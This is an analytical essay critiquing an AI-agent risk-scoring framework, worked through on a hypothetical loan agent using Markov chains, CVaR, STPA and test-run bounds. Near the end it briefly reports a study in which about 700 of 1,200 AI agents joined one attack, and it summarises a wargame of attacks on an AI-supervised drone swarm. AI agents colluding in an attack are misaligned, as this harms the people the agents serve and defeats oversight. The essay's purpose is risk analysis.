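An analyst may multiply the K values of several safeguards on a path if their effects are roughly independent. Karim and colleagues warn against this when safeguards overlap, as the lender's lock and alarm do. Suppose the alarm always prevents the loss when staff notice it. With the illustrative rates from the Bayesian network, the two safeguards then have K values of 10 and 2.5, which multiply to 25. But because both tend to fail on busy days, they fail together 6% of the time, and their true combined K is 1/0.06, or about 17.

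A safeguard that makes a loss smaller but no less likely doesn't fit the formula well. If the alarm lets staff recover half the money after every theft, neither the probability of a theft nor K changes. The analyst could halve S, but that would break the rule by putting a safeguard's effect in the numerator.

### The Markov chain behind K

Karim and colleagues calculate P₀ and P₁ using a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the state can change at any moment. Jajapy's documentation page *Continuous Time Markov Chain (CTMC)* explains that each possible move has a rate r, and that the chance it happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−rt). If several moves are possible, the first to happen determines the next state.

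The chain has six operating states: safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The catastrophic state is *absorbing*, meaning the chain can't leave it, so the probability of catastrophe is the chance that the chain is in that state when the horizon ends. Safeguards change the transition rates between states, for instance by making detection faster.

Here is a much smaller chain with invented rates. A robot with a compromised sensor crashes at a rate of 2 per second. One possible safeguard contains the fault permanently, also at a rate of 2 per second. Another merely slows the crash rate to 1 per second. The chance of a crash within t seconds is 1 − e^(−2t) with no safeguard, ½(1 − e^(−4t)) with containment, and 1 − e^(−t) with slowing:

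| Horizon | Crash with no safeguard | Crash with containment | K of containment | Crash with slowing | K of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 18.1% | 16.5% | 1.10 | 9.5% | 1.90 |
| 0.75 seconds | 77.7% | 47.5% | 1.64 | 52.8% | 1.47 |
| 10 seconds | Almost 100% | 50.0% | 2.00 | Almost 100% | 1.00 |

Slowing looks much better than containment over a tenth of a second. Over ten seconds, slowing has no benefit because it only postpones the crash, while containment prevents half of all crashes. An analyst who uses the wrong time horizon could therefore choose the less effective safeguard.

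Karim and colleagues say that the horizon should depend on the field, from milliseconds for some machines to minutes or longer for office software. Yet they use 0.75 seconds for both of their cases, a warehouse robot and a banking agent that handles loan documents. That is sensible for a robot that has to stop before it hits something, but too short to show much about a loan. They describe it as only a "short-window operational slice" of the banking agent's work. The lender's agent paid 85 minutes after the checker passed the application. If payments occurred at a constant rate with that average delay, the chance of one within 0.75 seconds would be about 0.015%. The lender would need a horizon of at least a day to see what its payment lock does.

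Over a longer horizon, the chain's constant rates would cause another problem, because they don't depend on how long a file has already waited. On Tuesday, the reviewer opened the file 18 hours and 55 minutes after the pass. If the analyst used only the two average delays, the chain would put the chance of review before payment at 7%. The actual chance was zero, because nobody reviews an afternoon file until the next morning and the agent has to pay within two hours. The analyst could fix this by adding states for the time of day, but she would then have more rates to estimate.

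Each of the six operating states also has an observable and an unobservable version, which would make twelve states, but Karim and colleagues count ten. Ten would be correct if two of the six, perhaps safe and catastrophic, had only one version each. Their paper leaves the exact structure and the rates to the released code, so it isn't clear from the text which states are missing. The definition of K is the same either way, but someone who rebuilt the chain from the paper might get different numbers.

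### The penalty for poor observability

The unobservable states matter for a separate part of the score. Suppose the lender's agent makes a mistaken decision and keeps no log of its reasons. Nothing terrible may happen for weeks, but a reviewer couldn't reconstruct what went wrong. Karim and colleagues calculate the expected time that the system spends in such a state, degraded but not yet catastrophic, and hard to observe. They multiply this time by a weight and add it to the risk:

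reported score = risk + w × expected unobservable time.

They keep this penalty out of K because a safeguard can make catastrophe less likely without improving the audit trail. Adding the two parts together can obscure this distinction, so the lender would do better to report them separately.

The weight also has to convert seconds into risk points, although its value reflects only how much the organisation cares about governance. The formula defines the expected time so that it can't exceed the horizon. With a horizon of 0.75 seconds and the banking agent's weight of 0.9, the penalty therefore adds at most 0.675 points to a score of almost a million. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is negligible here.

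They report that the penalty, with a weight of 0.85, becomes the largest part of the score in simulations of cancer care over a 12-hour hospital shift. Twelve hours is 43,200 seconds, so the formula allows a penalty of up to 36,720 points, which is less than 4% of the banking agent's score. Unless they rescaled the penalty, the rest of the hospital score must have been far smaller than in their two main cases.

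### The robot and the banking agent

The robot's path begins with a false sensor reading. This corrupts the robot's data and delays its computation, so it misses a deadline for stopping and ends up moving unsafely or hitting something. The banking agent's path is the one the lender's case is based on, in which a corrupted record leads to misuse of a workflow. Karim and colleagues calculated a score for each path, then introduced a fault at the start of the path in 5,000 simulated runs:

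| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with safeguards (P₁) | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Catastrophe without safeguards (P₀ = K × P₁) | 77.3% | 29.9% |
| Severity (S) | 1,800,000 | 900,000 |
| Amplification (A) | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| Simulated mean | 2,553,038 | 954,231 |
| Simulated 95th percentile | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The safeguards prevent about 35% of catastrophes on the robot's failure path and 25% on the banking agent's. Even with them, the robot has slightly less than a 50% chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the next three-quarters of a second.

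The researchers also weakened one safeguard at a time. The robot's score rose most when they weakened response or detection, which makes sense for a machine that has to stop quickly. The banking agent's score rose most when they weakened detection, and changed only modestly when they weakened response or recovery. That result might not hold over a longer horizon, since the 0.75-second horizon leaves little time to respond or recover.

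Karim and colleagues also claim that their method can compare the value of detecting a fault in the data layer with the value of containing it in the actuator layer. The experiment doesn't test this, because it varies detection, response and recovery but not the layers where they operate. The chain's states also don't record which layer a fault has reached. A path with five steps and a path with two will have the same K if the analyst gives them the same rates. The path affects K only through the analyst's choice of rates and other inputs, so the link between mechanism and magnitude is looser than they suggest.

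The scores are uncalibrated. Karim and colleagues say the scores don't represent money or physical damage and should be used only for comparison. Their first item of future work is to replace the expert-assigned inputs with measurements from real deployments. The simulated means are within 1.3% of the calculated scores, but this shows only that the simulation agrees with the formula. Neither the scores nor the simulated means were checked against the behaviour of a real robot or bank.

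The inputs are far from real frequencies. In the banking case, for example, the published numbers imply that F × Rᵢ × E is about 1.15. Karim and colleagues define F over the time horizon, which is 0.75 seconds in this case. If Rᵢ and E are fractions, then taken literally, more than one attack starts every 0.75 seconds, or over 5,000 an hour.

Even comparisons of scores need care. The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, and its severity times amplification is 2.64 times as large. The other factors almost cancel, because F × Rᵢ × E is about 15% higher for the robot and its safeguards are about 14% stronger. The ranking therefore comes almost entirely from somebody's decision that a collision is twice as severe as a misused workflow. If a bank set the severity of a misused workflow at 3 million, its agent would score higher than the robot.

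### When two paths get the same score

Suppose safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.4 on one path and from 0.002 to 0.001 on another. K is 2 for both. If each path's numerator is 100,000, both paths score 50,000, even though the first is still 400 times as likely to end in catastrophe.

The obvious reply is that the numerators wouldn't be the same, because an analyst would give the less dangerous path a lower reachability or exploitability. To see whether this works, substitute P₀/P₁ for K and rearrange the formula:

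risk = F × (Rᵢ × E / P₀) × P₁ × S × A.

If Rᵢ × E equals P₀, the part in brackets is 1. The score is then an ordinary expected loss, the number of times the path starts multiplied by the chance of catastrophe and by the resulting harm. In the example, the analyst would set Rᵢ × E to 0.8 for the first path and 0.002 for the second, and their scores would correctly differ by a factor of 400.

But the definitions don't require her to do this. Reachability is about access and exploitability is about technical feasibility, while P₀ also depends on how fast the fault spreads and when the horizon ends. A forger might easily plant a false record that is certain to cause a loss, but not until a week later. With a one-hour horizon, P₀ would be close to zero even though Rᵢ and E were both close to 1.

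The two case studies suggest a different reading, because their simulations start with a fault already in the system. F, Rᵢ and E therefore seem to describe how often such a fault gets in, while P₀ and P₁ describe what happens afterwards. If so, the expected loss is F × Rᵢ × E × P₁ × S × A, and the published scores are too high by a factor of 1/P₀. Multiplying them by P₀ gives about 1.98 million for the robot and 289,000 for the banking agent, which makes the robot nearly seven times as risky as the banking agent, instead of 2.65 times.

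The analyst could easily fix this problem by multiplying by P₁ instead of dividing by K, after deciding exactly where F, Rᵢ and E stop and the Markov chain begins. This would also work for perfect safeguards. If nobody can override a lock, P₁ is zero and calculating K requires dividing by zero, even though the remaining risk on that path is zero.

K works well as it is for choosing between safeguards on a single path. The other factors stay the same, so a safeguard with twice the K leaves half the risk, and the lender can compare safeguards without knowing how many forgers to expect. Deciding whether to spend money on the payment tool or the mail tool is harder because the two paths have different numerators.

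Multiplying the factors causes a further problem if they depend on each other. Karim and colleagues acknowledge treating the factors as independent. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised a simpler formula of the same type, used in several methods for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. He argued that its limitations could prevent people from spending resources where they would reduce risk most.

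For example, suppose the lender's payment lock is down for maintenance half of all days, and a forger has a convincing payslip ready half of all days. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a quarter. But a forger who can find out when the lock is down will have his payslips ready on exactly those days, so the correct probability is a half. Karim and colleagues assume an adversary who is trying to cause harm, and such a person has good reason to make the conditions coincide.

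### What the composition theorem covers

The paper's title calls the framework "compositional", which might suggest that scores for the parts of a system combine into a score for the whole. DSN's *Conference Program* (2026), the schedule of an international conference on dependable computing, lists the paper in a joint workshop session in June. One of the workshops was about "composable resilience", and its announcement, DSN's *CRAI 2026* (2026), encourages researchers to break complex agent workflows into modules with explicit interfaces and verifiable properties.

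Karim and colleagues use "composable" in a narrower sense. They call a framework structurally composable if the same layers and failure modes can describe paths in different fields. They call it quantitatively composable if the same formula scores every valid path and each factor has the same meaning throughout.

Karim and colleagues prove that a single path has a well-defined score if the path is valid, the analyst can give each factor in the numerator a value, and the Markov chain produces a well-defined K. The proof puts these values into the formula, and it is correct except when K is zero. But the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion, and one could prove a similar theorem about almost any formula for risk. Karim and colleagues are fairly modest about the result, and say that the paper's purpose is to fix the meaning of the terms and show that the mapping from path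 to score exists.

The theorem doesn't cover how to combine scores from different paths. The lender's board would want a figure for the whole workflow, which has at least three paths. If the scores were expected losses in dollars, the analyst could add them, because averages add even when the events depend on each other. But she would have to count each loss only once. If she listed Tuesday's theft under both a forged-documents path and an early-payments path, the total would include the same $40,000 twice.

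Splitting a path into several lowers the score of each. Suppose the analyst replaces the late-review path with five paths, one for each kind of document that a forger might use. If the five kinds are equally common, each path gets a fifth of the original frequency and a fifth of the score. A lender that acted only on paths above a certain score might then ignore all five, although its total risk hadn't changed.

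Valuing a safeguard that affects several paths also requires a total across them. A second reviewer might catch forged payslips, misdirected files and early payments, but each path's score would show only part of the benefit. Karim and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't yet cover systems in which several agents have overlapping safeguards, but the lender would have this difficulty even with one agent.

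### From a score to tail risk

Karim and colleagues criticise the usual CVaR calculation for ignoring paths, but they don't calculate a CVaR for their own paths. They report the mean and some percentiles of the simulated scores. The 95th percentile of the robot's simulated scores, 6,766,279, is their VaR at α = 0.95. Averaging the highest 250 of the 5,000 scores would have given the CVaR with no further simulation.

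Even that CVaR wouldn't measure the worst accidents. According to the paper, the simulated distribution reflects uncertainty about the inputs, such as how severe a collision would be or how far the harm would spread. A score at the 95th percentile is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the path's overall risk, not the loss from an unusually bad run.

The difference is clearest when the inputs are known exactly. If the lender uses the formula to calculate expected loss, the $1.2 million loss that occurs in one year out of a hundred will score $12,000 a year in every simulation. The 95th percentile and the CVaR of the scores will therefore both be $12,000, but the CVaR of the *losses* at α = 0.99 will still be $1.2 million.

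The Markov chain could help produce the loss distribution needed to calculate CVaR. An analyst would first have to replace the default rates with measured ones, for example by counting how often staff override the lock and timing how long they take to notice an early payment. She could then simulate many complete runs, record which ones ended in catastrophe and assign a dollar loss to each, with smaller losses for runs where staff recovered some of the money.

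## A worked combination on the loan agent

Because there are only three failure paths, the lender's analyst can write down the loss distribution directly instead of simulating it. The analyst can therefore use STPA and CVaR together from beginning to end. This procedure is an illustration, not a published method, and all figures about the lender are still invented.

1. Use STPA to find the failure paths.
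2. Estimate each path's probability per run and the loss at its end.
3. Calculate the CVaR of the whole workflow.
4. For each possible safeguard, change the probabilities and losses it would affect, then calculate CVaR again.
5. Repeat the STPA on the workflow with the chosen safeguard, and return to step 2 if the paths have changed.

The first three steps use earlier results. In a single run, a false record costs $10,000 with probability 0.005, a file sent to the wrong recipient costs $50,000 with probability 0.001, and a late review costs $1 million with probability 0.0001.

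### Three safeguards compared

Suppose the lender can afford one of three safeguards this year. A record check confirms an applicant's income with the employer. A recipient check compares the address on an outgoing email with the one in the customer's record. The third is the payment lock. Each safeguard prevents 90% of the losses on one path and has no effect on the other two.

| Safeguard | Average loss per run | CVaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.999 |
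|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $20,000 | $145,000 |
| Record check | $155 | $15,500 | $145,000 |
| Recipient check | $155 | $15,500 | $113,000 |
| Payment lock | $110 | $11,000 | $59,500 |

The payment lock is best on all three measures. The two checks tie on the average because each prevents $45 of loss per run. They also tie at α = 0.99 because CVaR there is still the average multiplied by 100.

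At α = 0.999 the recipient check is better, because false records contribute nothing to that tail. The recipient check removes most of the $50,000 losses from it, and $10,000 losses take their place:

0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 + 0.8 × $10,000 = $113,000.

In FRIESA-K, all three safeguards would have a K of 10 on their own paths, so K alone wouldn't separate them either.

If the lender can afford a second safeguard next year, it should recalculate the savings. With the lock in place, adding the recipient check reduces CVaR at 0.999 from $59,500 to $23,900. This $35,600 reduction is slightly larger than the $32,000 reduction from the check alone, because misdirected files make up more of the tail once the lock is in place. The record check reduces CVaR at this level only if the lender also has the recipient check, by $3,000 without the lock and $3,900 with it.

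The assumption that each safeguard affects only one path is doubtful for the record check, because late-review losses also begin with forged documents. The assumption holds if the lender confirms incomes only for personal loans. If the check also covered business loans and worked equally well on them, it would prevent 90% of the late-review losses too. The average loss would fall to $65, below the lock's $110, and CVaR at 0.999 would match the lock's $59,500. The analyst can work this out from the failure paths but not from the list of losses.

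### What the lock does to the reviewers

The lender chooses the lock, and the analyst repeats the STPA, as Mylius recommends after safeguards are added. In the new diagram, the reviewer's approval releases the money. Before the lock was added, approving a forged application too hastily usually made no difference because the money had already gone.

This gives the analyst a new unsafe control action, in which the reviewer approves a flagged loan when its documents are forged. In one plausible loss scenario, every flagged applicant now waits for a reviewer, the queue grows, and customers complain. The reviewers' manager can see the queue's length but not how many forgeries get through, so she praises speed, and the reviewers start approving files in bulk.

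The table of safeguards would not show this, because the analyst entered the lock's 90% success rate as an input. Suppose hurried reviewers approve half of all forgeries. Staff still override the lock for 10% of forged applications, and reviewers now approve half of the other 90%, so 55% of the original late-review losses remain. The average loss is $155, the same as with either check. CVaR at 0.999 is $102,250, still lower than the recipient check's $113,000. If reviewers approved more than about 63% of forgeries, the recipient check would be better on CVaR too.

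The lender could respond by hiring another reviewer or by adding known forgeries to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. The second option would also let the analyst replace her guess with a measured rate.

The lock can also delay honest applicants. If it holds up one in fifty and the lender pays each delayed applicant $2,000, the average loss rises by $40 a run, from $110 to $150. CVaR at 0.999 stays at $59,500, because $2,000 is too small to reach that tail. A lender that tracked only this CVaR would miss nearly all of the harm the lock does to customers.

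Flehmig and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaked gas will become flammable within 200 seconds, and operators act on its warnings. A second design adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its inputs. Under the traditional risk equation, these additions should reduce risk. Flehmig and colleagues argue that they could increase it, because the operators' task becomes more complex and they need a way to resolve disagreements between the AI system, the monitor and their own judgement. The argument is plausible, but they compared the designs only qualitatively and did not measure whether risk changed.

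They propose multiplying the risk by a number between 0 and 2 that represents how well the technology, the operators and the organisation fit together. A single multiplier would be too coarse for the lender's workflow. Bulk approvals make late-review losses more likely but don't affect misdirected files, so the multiplier would change the total without showing that the lock had become less valuable. Changing the probability on the affected path is more informative.

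### A path left out of the calculation

The original STPA table included an unsafe control action that did not become one of the three paths: the agent leaves the income verifier's access to a file open after the check ends. If this happens routinely, a thief who breaks into the verifier's systems could copy thousands of customers' files, costing the lender $5 million. The probability of this loss is 0.00005 per run, or 1 in 20,000.

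Including this path raises the average loss from $200 to $450 and CVaR at 0.999 from $145,000 to $392,500:

0.05 × $5,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.85 × $50,000 = $392,500.

The lender's original figure was therefore much too low to use in deciding whether the workflow was safe enough. But the choice among the three safeguards hardly changes. The lock still reduces CVaR by $85,500, and the recipient check reduces it by $30,000 instead of $32,000. The effect on the choice is small only because the missing path is so rare. If its probability were 0.001, it would fill the whole tail, CVaR would be $5 million, and none of the three safeguards would reduce it.

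The analyst could easily have caught this omission by requiring every unsafe control action to have either a path in the calculation or a written reason for leaving it out. This check would not catch unsafe control actions she never thought of.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) provides some evidence on how many those might be. The paper describes a wargame in which a swarm of drones guards a base and an AI agent lets one person supervise all of them. The defending team used STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security, to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attacking team, which had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version and came up with 21 attacks.

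The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten attacks were at least partly successful. The drones investigated anything ambiguous, so one successful attack used decoys to lure a drone away from the real intruder. The defenders had also missed one hazard entirely, that of a drone becoming uncontrollable. This was one exercise with one pair of teams, so the 52% shouldn't be treated as a general rate of omission. It also doesn't measure probability or cost, which the lender would need to correct its CVaR.

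The lender can calculate how sensitive its figure is to loss paths the analyst missed. Each additional 1-in-100,000 chance of an unknown $5 million loss adds $49,500 to CVaR at 0.999. The board can then decide whether it would still accept the workflow if the analyst had missed one such path, or five.

### How many test runs are enough?

Testing may not establish the probability of a path, even one the analyst knows about. The probability of a late-review loss, q, matters most here because the choice of safeguard depends on it. The lock reduces CVaR at 0.999 by $855 million × q, and the recipient check reduces it by $36,000 − $40 million × q. These reductions are equal when q is about 0.00004, so the lock is the better choice if late reviews cause a loss in more than about 1 run in 25,000.

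The assumed rate is 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 test runs would have a 37% chance of missing such a loss entirely. The table applies the 95% bound of 3/n to tests that find no loss, with the other two paths unchanged:

| Test runs with no late-review loss | Upper bound on its probability | Upper bound on CVaR at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | $335,000 |
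| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $145,000 |
| 75,000 | 1 in 25,000 | $88,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $59,500 |

After 30,000 perfect runs, or thirty years of business at 1,000 applications a year, the lender still couldn't rule out the CVaR it started with. It would need 75,000 perfect runs to show that the recipient check was the better purchase.

Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that two thousand runs of a model typically produce no failure, "but zero is not a rate". For a given relative precision, a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10%, the lender would need about 100 losses, or a million runs. ALE avoids this by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's outputs, which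 makes failures more common. It measures the failures there and works back to the original rate. A lender that rents its model probably doesn't have the access this requires.

Another approach is to look for near-failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, even if it usually produces a good one. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a small test can forecast the worst query in a much larger set. The paper used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries.

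An estimate within a factor of ten would be accurate enough for the wrong-recipient path. If the path's true probability were ten times higher or lower than 0.001, CVaR at 0.999 would still be between $113,000 and $145,000. For late reviews, the same error would put CVaR anywhere from $59,500 to $1 million. The method also wouldn't help much with late reviews, because the rare event there is the forger's arrival, not an odd output from the agent.

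The lender can use the failure path to design a cheaper test. It can take the forgers' arrival rate from its fraud records, so it only has to send a few hundred forged applications through the actual workflow and count how many get past the lock.

Testing steps separately saves even more effort when a loss requires several rare mistakes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance of such a loss when the tests find no failures. Suppose a loss requires two mistakes, and the lender tests for each one 300 times without seeing either. By this method, the lender can be 95% confident that the chance of both is below about 1 in 40,000. Getting the same assurance from complete runs would take about 120,000 runs without a loss.

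The saving depends on the strong assumption that the second mistake is no more likely after the first than it was in the tests. If the two mistakes could depend on each other in any way, the same 600 tests would support a bound of only about 1 in 200, according to an earlier result that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite. The lender has reason to worry about such dependence, since its lock and alarm both tend to fail on busy days.

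Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages of a task. Under their assumptions, and with 97.5% confidence, a model's chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the chance stays below 1% for only up to ten attempts, each at a single stage. A forger who can keep a verified customer account after the lender refuses his first loan also keeps his progress.

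### Borrowing data from similar systems

A lender with a new agent may have no useful loss records at all. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with the distribution of losses from a similar process. The lender could use its records from the years when clerks read the payslips, then add a small probability ε of an extreme loss that clerks would never have caused:

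F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F_clerks(x) + ε × F_extreme(x),

where each F gives the probability of a loss no larger than x. An expert chooses ε and the shape of the extreme part, and the analyst revises both as the agent produces its own records. Alternatively, she can start with the clerks' distribution unchanged, refit it to new data and test whether it still has the right shape.

This is a sensible start, and it makes the guess about extreme losses explicit. But new data will correct the estimates of common losses long before it corrects ε. If the extreme loss occurs once in 10,000 runs, the expert's first guess could largely determine CVaR for a decade.

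To connect the stages of a workflow, Perrier uses two kinds of model. A Markov chain suits stages that are either working or failing in some way. A *copula* suits quantities such as cost or delay; it joins their separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen kind of dependence. Perrier tried both on an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. "Partial AI" means that AI does only the picking:

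| Model | Use of AI | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Partial | 10.86 | 37.78 | 44.82 |
| Copula | Full | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Partial | 40.36 | 127.64 | 165.64 |
| Markov chain | Full | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

In the copula model, full AI has the lowest VaR but the highest CVaR, so comparing VaR alone would miss its larger tail losses. Perrier concludes that using AI typically lowers the mean but makes the tail heavier. Only one of the four comparisons against the no-AI case fits that description. Partial AI improves both figures in the copula model, and AI makes both worse in the Markov model.

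Some of the inputs are also odd. The rare "extreme" forecasting error averages 3.74, less than half the size of a typical ordinary error. The copula total seems to add a percentage error, which can be negative, to two lengths of time, so a bad enough forecast could cancel out a late delivery. The example shows how to do the calculation, but its results are not evidence of whether AI makes workflows riskier.

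### When many runs fail together

Dependence matters between runs as well as between stages. If the lender grows to 100 runs a day, its late-review losses will average $10,000 a day regardless of how losses in different runs are related.

If the runs are independent, about one day in a hundred has a million-dollar loss, and two on the same day are very rare. The daily CVaR at 0.999 is about $1.05 million. Suppose instead that all the losses come from a shared fault, such as a software update that disables the lock, and that forgers exploit it in every run that day. This happens on one day in 10,000 and costs $100 million. The average loss is still $10,000 a day, but the CVaR is $10 million.

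Two other measures would mislead the lender. CVaR at 0.99 is exactly $1 million whether or not the fault is shared. VaR at 0.999 falls from $1 million to zero when the fault is shared, because more than 99.9% of days then have no loss.

A fault that hits all 100 runs is the worst case, and most real ones would hit fewer. Engineers often describe intermediate cases with a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default for such failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic systems. For the lender, it has these effects:

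| Share of late-review losses from the shared fault | Daily CVaR at 0.999 |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1.05 million |
| 10% | $2.03 million |
| 50% | $5.96 million |
| 100% | $10 million |

Even a 10% share nearly doubles the tail risk. Real AI agents can also be far from independent. In August 2026, METR (an AI evaluation organisation) and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

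Measuring how often pairs of runs fail together may not reveal a shared fault of this kind. For example, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 language models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula, the type Perrier uses, predicted only about 2% when fitted to how often pairs of models failed together. Another type of copula, which allows more dependence in the extremes, predicted 2.6%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 3.0%, is above both predictions.

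This is also a reason to be careful about using a second agent as a safeguard. In experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), the odds that one agent would fail were at least 18 times higher when the other had failed, even with models from different vendors. A second copy of the same model added "almost no independent evidence". *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that agents built on different models may still share a prompt and a source of evidence. At the lender, two agents that read the same forged payslip would both use the same false income figure.

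Adding agents also can't make a system more reliable than the part that combines their answers. If three agents vote on each payment and the program that counts the votes fails once in 1,000 runs, a fourth agent won't reduce that rate.

A daily cap would do more. Suppose the payment tool can't pay out more than $5 million a day in large loans without a manager's approval. If all late-review losses come from the shared fault, the cap reduces their daily CVaR at 0.999 from $10 million to $500,000, as long as managers don't approve the excess in bulk. An analyst who modelled one run at a time would see no benefit, because no single loan comes near the cap.
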